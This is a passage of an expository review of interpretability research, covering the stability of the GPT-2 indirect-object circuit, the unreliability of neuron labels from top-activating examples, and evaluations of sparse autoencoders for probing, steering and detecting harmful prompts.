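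The missing parts carried information that the algorithm leaves out. In 107 of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the mistake depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from an object word such as "bone" with that from "snack", the circuit chose the right name. Much of this influence passed through the S-inhibition heads, which steered the name movers less strongly away from the repeated name. The result supports the roles that Wang and colleagues gave these heads, but also shows that they respond to more than repetition.

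### Different circuits from the same network

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most researchers now use automated methods, which score every connection and keep the most important ones. With these methods, researchers can repeat a search many times and see whether it finds the same circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) compared the circuits found when the input sentences varied, using three models and three tasks, including IOI in GPT-2 small. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 when they drew new samples from the same set of sentences and 0.799 when they paraphrased the sentences. They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

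Some of this instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher developed a method that gives equal or higher overlap between samples. But they also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded sentences, on IOI and other tasks. A circuit averaged over 15 sentence patterns, like Wang's, may therefore not describe exactly how the model processes any one of them.

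Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts would file the same circuit if a company had to submit one as evidence of how its system works, as it might under the EU's AI Act. Mahale analyzed IOI in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of options for seven analysis choices, with every option taken from published software. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the plan and the thresholds for success and drafted an abstract for either outcome. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mostly uses.

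Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour is in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

The low overlap is partly due to differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and more than a third had at least 5,000. A circuit with ten connections can't have an overlap above 0.2% with one of 5,000, and nearly a quarter of all pairs were at least this unequal. Mahale made a fairer comparison by looking only at circuits of equal size and only at which layers they mostly use. Pairs still disagreed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The analyses find something real, but on this question they are not much more consistent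 than chance.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different IOI circuits in GPT-2 by penalising connections that an earlier search had selected. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in the intact network, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

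However, a network may contain a circuit that can do a task but not use that circuit. Starting from the 11 connections that 20 of their circuits had in common, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Its only attention head is one that Wang and colleagues had classified as a negative name mover. With most of its inputs set to zero, this head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers a name's score each time the name appears. John appears twice, so its score falls further and the circuit chooses the other name. Choosing between two names is easy enough that a circuit can succeed by a method that has little to do with the full network's.

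### Could many circuits express one mechanism?

Two circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They changed only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

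The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the differences had no detectable function. Connections found only with rare words helped just as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word runs also didn't disrupt the task. To check that their method could detect real differences, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the method told the two mechanisms apart.

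This is convincing for the kind of variation they studied, and it probably explains much of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled sentences. It is less convincing for Mahale's result. Changing the ablation or the measure of success, unlike changing the words, changes what the circuit has to do. Mahale also compared how the circuits behave, and they agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since many of Mahale's circuits were tiny, some may have been too poor to behave like any other circuit.

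Even if a single mechanism underlies all the good circuits, that only supports claims about the mechanism. Another reasonable analysis would probably still contradict a researcher's claim that a particular set of connections is *the* circuit for a task.

### What remains of the 2022 account

The roles of the main heads have held up best. Name movers copy names, S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one, and earlier heads detect the repetition. Nainani and colleagues found the same heads at work in new kinds of sentences, and Zhang and colleagues traced many of the network's mistakes through them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) broke the network's activity into features instead of heads, and its results closely matched the original account. It also found subtle differences between sentences that name John first and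 those that name Mary first.

The three-step algorithm is a good approximation for sentences with one repeated name. It leaves out the effects of the object and of name order, and it doesn't explain how the network chooses when both names are repeated. The backup heads are real, but dropout is not needed to explain them, and they may not be backups in any meaningful sense. The gap of 3.09 made the claim to have found a complete circuit doubtful from the start.

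Wang and colleagues were fairly well calibrated in what they wrote. They said in the abstract that the three criteria support the explanation but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding", and much of the later criticism concerns gaps they had reported themselves. They presented dropout as a hypothesis and asked others to test it. Their main oversight was reporting 87% without showing how much it would change under an equally reasonable test.

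## Verbal labels for single neurons

Researchers tested the roles of GPT-2's attention heads by intervening on them. They often have much less evidence for the simpler claim that a single neuron responds to one thing, such as song titles or days of the week. To label a neuron, they run a large collection of texts through the network, pick out the few that produce the neuron's highest activations (the numbers it outputs), and name the neuron after what those texts have in common.

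Labeling a neuron "songs" implies that it is active when a text mentions songs and inactive otherwise. The examples that activate it most can't establish either claim. They may all mention songs even if the neuron is inactive for most mentions of songs, and it may respond to many other things a little less strongly.

### One neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this method to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron in BERT's final layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

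Any one of three datasets would have justified a confident label for neuron 221, but the labels would have differed. On the Quora dataset, the sentences that most activated the neuron were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event. On the novels, they described characters taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

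To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of the 768 numbers), and some contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
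|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators mostly saw real patterns, since they found far fewer in randomly chosen sentences. But the patterns depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The result for random directions is more damaging to the method. These directions seemed as meaningful as the neurons, though nobody would claim that BERT has a special unit for whatever a random direction picks out. The samples are small, but a method that yields a meaning for almost any direction provides little evidence that a particular neuron has one.

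Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion geometrically. Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. BERT puts similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset are the points furthest along its axis in that region. These points are often close together, so the sentences share a topic, but the top sentences in another dataset may share a different one. In the same way, the northernmost buildings in one city may all be warehouses and those in another all student flats, even though "north" doesn't mean "warehouse" or "student flat".

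They checked this by comparing the distances between the top sentences with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. These distances overlapped about two and a half times as much where annotators had found a pattern as where they had not. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences on average, so some patterns probably depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

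Some meanings did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words. Chance would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time in a single dataset, and almost never in all four. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor way to find these meanings, because every sentence involves several concepts and the ten may share a concept other than the one the neuron responds to.

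### Labels written by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the method at OpenAI. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and gave every label a score:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, along with its activation on each token, and writes a short label.
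2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

This improves on judging labels by eye, because the label has to predict something. The team also tried replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the network's output changed. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the team found the correlation a reasonable substitute for this more demanding test and mostly used the correlation.

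Most labels scored poorly. The average in one early layer was 0.147, and only about 0.6% of all neurons reached 0.8. OpenAI disclosed this in its post of the same name, which makes a much weaker claim than its title. OpenAI wrote that a score of 0.8 means that, "according to GPT-4", the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that high-scoring labels could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and didn't cover a neuron's effects on the rest of the network.

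The team also took random directions in the layer with the 0.147 average and adjusted each one to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. They may have been easier to explain, but given the experiment with BERT, a high score isn't enough to show that the network uses a direction.

Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed that many labels were too broad. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a label predicting activity on every "stop" still gets a high score, even though it is wrong about most uses of the word.

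### Testing the most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. In their observational test, they treated a label as the claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and nothing else.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write sentences containing words that fit each label. The label's precision is the share of these words that activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. The label's recall is the share of those words that GPT-3.5 judged to fit the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

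Precision averaged 0.64, so neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that fitted their labels. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the words that activated neurons did not fit their labels. The F1 score, which combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, averaged 0.56. Labels taken at random from other neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain real information.

The mistakes were often systematic. For example, two of GPT-4's labels reflected real patterns but described them wrongly. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another, labeled as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "drastic" and "major".

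A label can score well and still have poor precision because the original score used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the error can affect the score only if one of the random excerpts contains that year. If one excerpt in a thousand does, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five will.

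Among the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of these labels scored between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still be informative over a wider range. The observational test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero. Still, a score of 0.95 instead of 0.85 was not a good reason to trust a label more.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". With a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether mozzarella counts, or all Italian food. It is easy to be confident in a vague label because it is hard to prove wrong.

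### Does the network use what the label describes?

The other test was activation patching. If the network uses a neuron to determine the year, copying that neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues used tasks of this kind that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. This is weak evidence against any particular label, because many neurons may contribute to each task.

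They therefore also swapped the activations of larger and larger groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels and scores did about as well as random groups, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Groups chosen for how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the full effect. The comparison slightly favours these groups, because the researchers chose them using the test's own inputs. But it shows that some neurons matter much more than others for these tasks, and that GPT-4's labels mostly didn't help find them.

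### What the top examples leave out

The table describes an invented neuron with the label "days of the week", which was active 1,000 times in a sample of text.

| Average activation | Times active | On a day of the week | On something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 800 | 90 | 710 |

A researcher who reads the top 20 examples finds a day of the week in every one. But the label fits only 200 of the 1,000 cases, so its recall is 20%. Weighting the cases by activation raises recall only to 31%, because days of the week account for 900 of the total activation of 2,860. The table also leaves out any mentions of days of the week that didn't activate the neuron, which would lower the label's precision.

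How much this matters depends on whether the weaker activations affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They ablated its neurons one at a time and recorded how performance changed on each of 50,000 images. One popular labelling method uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, and on average these accounted for 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% of images for only 31%.

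Each of the top 15 images mattered more than eight times as much as an average image, but 15 images are far too few to make up much of the total. The measure also adds up helpful and harmful effects without letting them cancel, so thousands of tiny changes can make up a large part of it. Even so, ignoring the weaker activations can hide one of a neuron's roles. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing such neurons as weighted sums of several concepts.

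Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several distinct concepts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuronScope* that single-pass labeling methods still struggle with these neurons. One response is to label learned features instead of neurons, although researchers disagree about how polysemantic most neurons are.

### Scores that can't detect a bad label

Many scores exist for judging whether a neuron's label is right, but some barely change when the label gets much worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores by checking whether each one fell, as a useful score should, when a label was made too narrow or too broad. They started with a label that fitted the neuron and a list of the inputs it applied to. They narrowed the label by randomly removing about half of the inputs, and broadened it by adding random inputs until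 the list was about twice as long.

The checks covered neurons and similar units from image and language models. The table gives the share of these units for which some scores fell.

| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
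| Correlation, ordinary random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top examples measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the label covers. Broadening a label can't lower its recall, so by this measure "animal" is as good a label as "pet" for a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs.

Most of the other failures occur because the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 texts and the correct label applies to exactly those. If a label also applies to 10 other texts, precision falls from 100% to 50%, because the neuron is active on only half the texts the label applies to. Accuracy, the share of all texts on which the label and the neuron agree, falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all texts and the label doesn't apply to them.

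The score from Bills and colleagues is a correlation calculated on a mixture of top and random examples. This mixture makes the score behave more like recall, which explains why labels that were too broad could do so well. Correlation on an ordinary random sample passed both checks, as did F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the label applies and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one is true).

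Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, so they also tested the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as those that give an image classifier's final answer. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and roughly 0 is guessing. Ordinary correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for the version of correlation with extra top examples.

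Researchers have relied on top examples partly because checking labels against more images is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimate that paying people to check one label against 50,000 images costs about $600. They reduced this to $2.16 by choosing the most informative images and correcting for raters' mistakes. They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks. The best method was their own, which fits labels to the whole range of activations, but even its labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. Newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the top images and produce labels that are too specific.

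## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Many researchers came to think that most neurons are polysemantic, so they looked for better units to label. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features out of many. They hoped each feature would stand for one concept.

### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things is one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites it as a reason to stop using neurons as the unit of study. The paper also reports the same problem in a small language model, where one neuron was active on academic citations and many unrelated kinds of text.

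The leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of its activity, instead of a neuron of its own:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the network's activity at one point, written as a list of n numbers. Each f is the direction for one concept, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the a's are zero at any moment, and m, the number of concepts, is much larger than n.

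Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, with directions 120° apart: A is (0, 1), B is (−0.87, −0.5) and C is (0.87, −0.5). The second neuron changes with all three concepts, so it looks like a meaningless mixture. But later layers can still tell the concepts apart by multiplying the activity by each concept's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the network can ignore negative readings. If A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. A network with thousands of neurons has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, which interfere with each other much less.

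### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activity. It has two steps:

1. The encoder calculates a strength for each feature, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength.
2. The decoder gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds everything up to get a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

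Training adjusts both steps to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the features' strengths multiplied by a constant, λ, which penalises the SAE for using many features. Suppose one description of some activity uses two features with strengths 3 and 1 and has a squared error of 0.5, while another uses a single feature with strength 3.5 and has a squared error of 0.7. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so training favours the first description. If λ is 1, the losses are 4.5 and 4.2, so training favours the second. By choosing λ, the researcher partly determines which features the SAE finds.

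The formula has no term for concepts. A short and accurate description of the activity might not use the same directions as the network, though researchers assume it will. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that earlier mathematical work on the same kind of problem had shown that a good reconstruction need not recover the original directions.

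### What Anthropic claimed

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researcher Stephen Casper had tried to forecast that paper's results. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) write that both papers claim that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can use these features to steer a model.

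The evidence for the first claim was mostly examples and ratings. The one-layer model had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, which the 2023 paper called "effectively invisible in the neuron basis". A rater also scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many were active on the same concept in several languages, and in both images and text. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, so a language model had to write most of the labels, using a method like the one OpenAI applied to neurons.

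To test the second claim, Anthropic set features to unnatural values and observed what the model wrote. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk". After the researchers fixed a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude answered "Walk across the bridge".

Anthropic's 2023 paper also said that the features were probably not "completely monosemantic", because their weak activations might have other meanings, and that some might not be interpretable at all. The 2024 paper estimated that its SAEs were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes, added that a feature is often active on one prompt but not on another that fits its label equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might respond to a description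 of one kind of flower but not another. Either the feature doesn't match the concept or the label is too imprecise.

This evidence is enough to support the claim that many features are interpretable and that some can steer a model. It is weaker evidence that these features are the network's actual units of computation. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so the experiment shows what the feature's direction can do rather than what it normally does. There is also no list of the model's real concepts to compare the features with. Other researchers therefore asked whether SAEs help with tasks where success is easier to measure.

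### SAE probes and simple baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests SAEs on probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some fact about a text from a network's internal activity. If SAEs separate the activity into real concepts, a probe that uses a few SAE features should need less training data and be less affected by misleading data than one that uses the raw activity.

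They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the model's raw activity, including logistic regression, which assigns a weight to every number in that activity. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example.

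With 113 tasks and many SAEs to choose from, some SAE probes will beat the baselines on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by choosing among methods as a practitioner would. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on one set of data and scored it on another. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

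They had expected this, since an SAE loses some information and a simple probe needs no help when data are plentiful. The more important tests made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
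| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed inputs | New languages, altered names and similar changes, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two rows, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the data they would have used to choose a method were corrupted or unrepresentative.

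They also re-examined several results that had seemed to favour SAEs. When they let SAE probes use the whole text instead of only its last token, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the baseline the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%. SAE features also revealed faults in the datasets. One feature picked out ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical, and others showed that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. But when the researchers properly examined logistic regression on the raw activity, it revealed the same faults.

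Kantamneni and colleagues have since said this happened throughout the project. They kept believing promising results at first, but the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they worked hard on a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more credible. The pattern also suggests that papers reporting an advantage over a weak baseline deserve less confidence.

### Harmful intent and the decision at Google DeepMind

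In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published notes on a similar project. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs could do something useful that other methods could not. The task they chose was detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text added to get a model to comply.

Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution. The test prompts came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data, but thought SAE probes might do better on new data because a probe with only a few meaningful features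 would have less opportunity to learn coincidental patterns.

The result was the opposite. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fit them and handled familiar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activity, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on new data.

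The comparison favoured the linear probe in one respect, because Smith and colleagues first used SAE features to clean their data. They noticed, for example, that a feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut and done worse on new prompts.

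The team deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs and moved to other topics. It called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also based the decision on negative results from other groups and on how rarely SAEs had beaten a good baseline. It still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, but doubted they would transform interpretability and guessed that the field had invested too much in them.

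It is less clear what the failed prediction shows about SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the coincidences as well as the real signal. Smith and colleagues write that they are now unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. But they began to doubt the argument only after the experiment, and a success would probably have raised their confidence in SAEs, so it was reasonable for them to lower it somewhat.

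### Planted features and random baselines

Whether an SAE is useful and whether it finds the network's real features are separate questions. Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs recover features, using artificial activations built from features they had chosen themselves.

The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each sample of activity combined about 20 of these directions, at varying strengths. The task was easier than it would be with a real network, because the researchers gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

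Researchers usually measure an SAE's quality by explained variance, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 if it is perfect. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three recovered only 3 out of 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and a learned one was above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The fourth type, TopK, which always keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 99.9% of the features.

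In real networks, some features are much more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues imitated this, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well without finding most of the features behind it. The low percentages slightly overstate the failure, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. Under the probabilities that the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all feature activations. However, a safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature. The test also made features occur independently of each other, unlike in real text.

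The second experiment used real activity from Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three random baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the features' directions were random and stayed fixed.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determined what each feature responds to, and training could change only its threshold and direction.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions started out random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

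The table gives the main comparison with these baselines.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a label predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the last measure, the experimenters tried, for instance, to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

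The scores are close, but the soft-frozen decoder, which produced the best baseline results, is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activity, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a lot. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two of the measures, with explained variance and editing scores both about 0.6. But they came close to the trained SAE at identifying concepts. In one comparison they scored 0.70 and 0.65, while the trained SAE scored 0.70 and guessing would score 0.50. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

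The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it the same way. Good labels and a high explained variance do not by themselves show that an SAE found the network's own concepts. Smith and colleagues also criticize label scores for usually giving every feature equal weight. An SAE could have thousands of rarely active features with perfect labels while a few unintelligible ones, active almost all the time, did most of the reconstruction. Weighting each feature by how often it is active would expose this.

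### Replicating the steering results

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's two main claims using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They could extract interpretable features and steer the model with them, so the basic results hold outside Anthropic. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the context, and how far they turned a feature up. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart, and some were active in unexpected places. Ronge and colleagues conclude that SAEs give compelling demonstrations in selected cases but are not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

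The fragility matters because automatic labels describe only which texts activate a feature, and Anthropic had used steering to check whether they also described the feature's effect. When a check depends on choosing the right layer and strength, a researcher can try several settings and has several chances to succeed. Ronge and colleagues couldn't show how fragile steering was in Claude 3 Sonnet because they had no access to that model and had to assume that similar networks contain similar features.

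Some steering failures may be due to the labels rather than the features. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), researchers chose labels by a different method from that of Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. With these labels, SAE steering did far better than in an earlier comparison and about as well as LoRA, a way of training a model further that takes little compute. A feature labelled "coffee" that does not make a model talk about coffee may have the wrong label. This result favours SAEs, but it also means that many of the labels researchers had relied on were poor guides to what the features do.

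### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs have argued that most of these tests evaluate them on the wrong tasks. In probing and steering, researchers already know which concept they are looking for and can train a tool for it on labelled examples, which an SAE does not receive. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think this distinction separates the existing negative results from the positive ones, and they suggest using SAEs to audit AI systems and to form hypotheses in the social and health sciences.

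Even the critical studies partly support this. Nobody at Google DeepMind had thought to check for question marks, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same dataset faults with logistic regression as with SAEs, but they say SAEs and the existing tools for browsing their features made this considerably easier. They also think their logistic regression method would miss a coincidence that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

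But the argument came after the negative results, and a distinction that fits known results may not predict new ones. Discovery is also harder to score than detection. If researchers look through thousands of features and report the interesting ones, they can't easily tell how much they missed or what another method would have found in the same time. In a fair test, researchers would hide several faults in a dataset or a model, give one group SAEs and another a good alternative, and count how many each group found by a deadline. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest a similar benchmark of interpretability work done under time pressure, and think SAEs might do best on it.

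### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the reason for using SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah contributed some of that evidence in 2019, when they found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and that nobody has published a second example.

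The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is a strong result if others can confirm it, because a network that mixes concepts for lack of neurons should still mix them when retrained at the same size.

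Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing".

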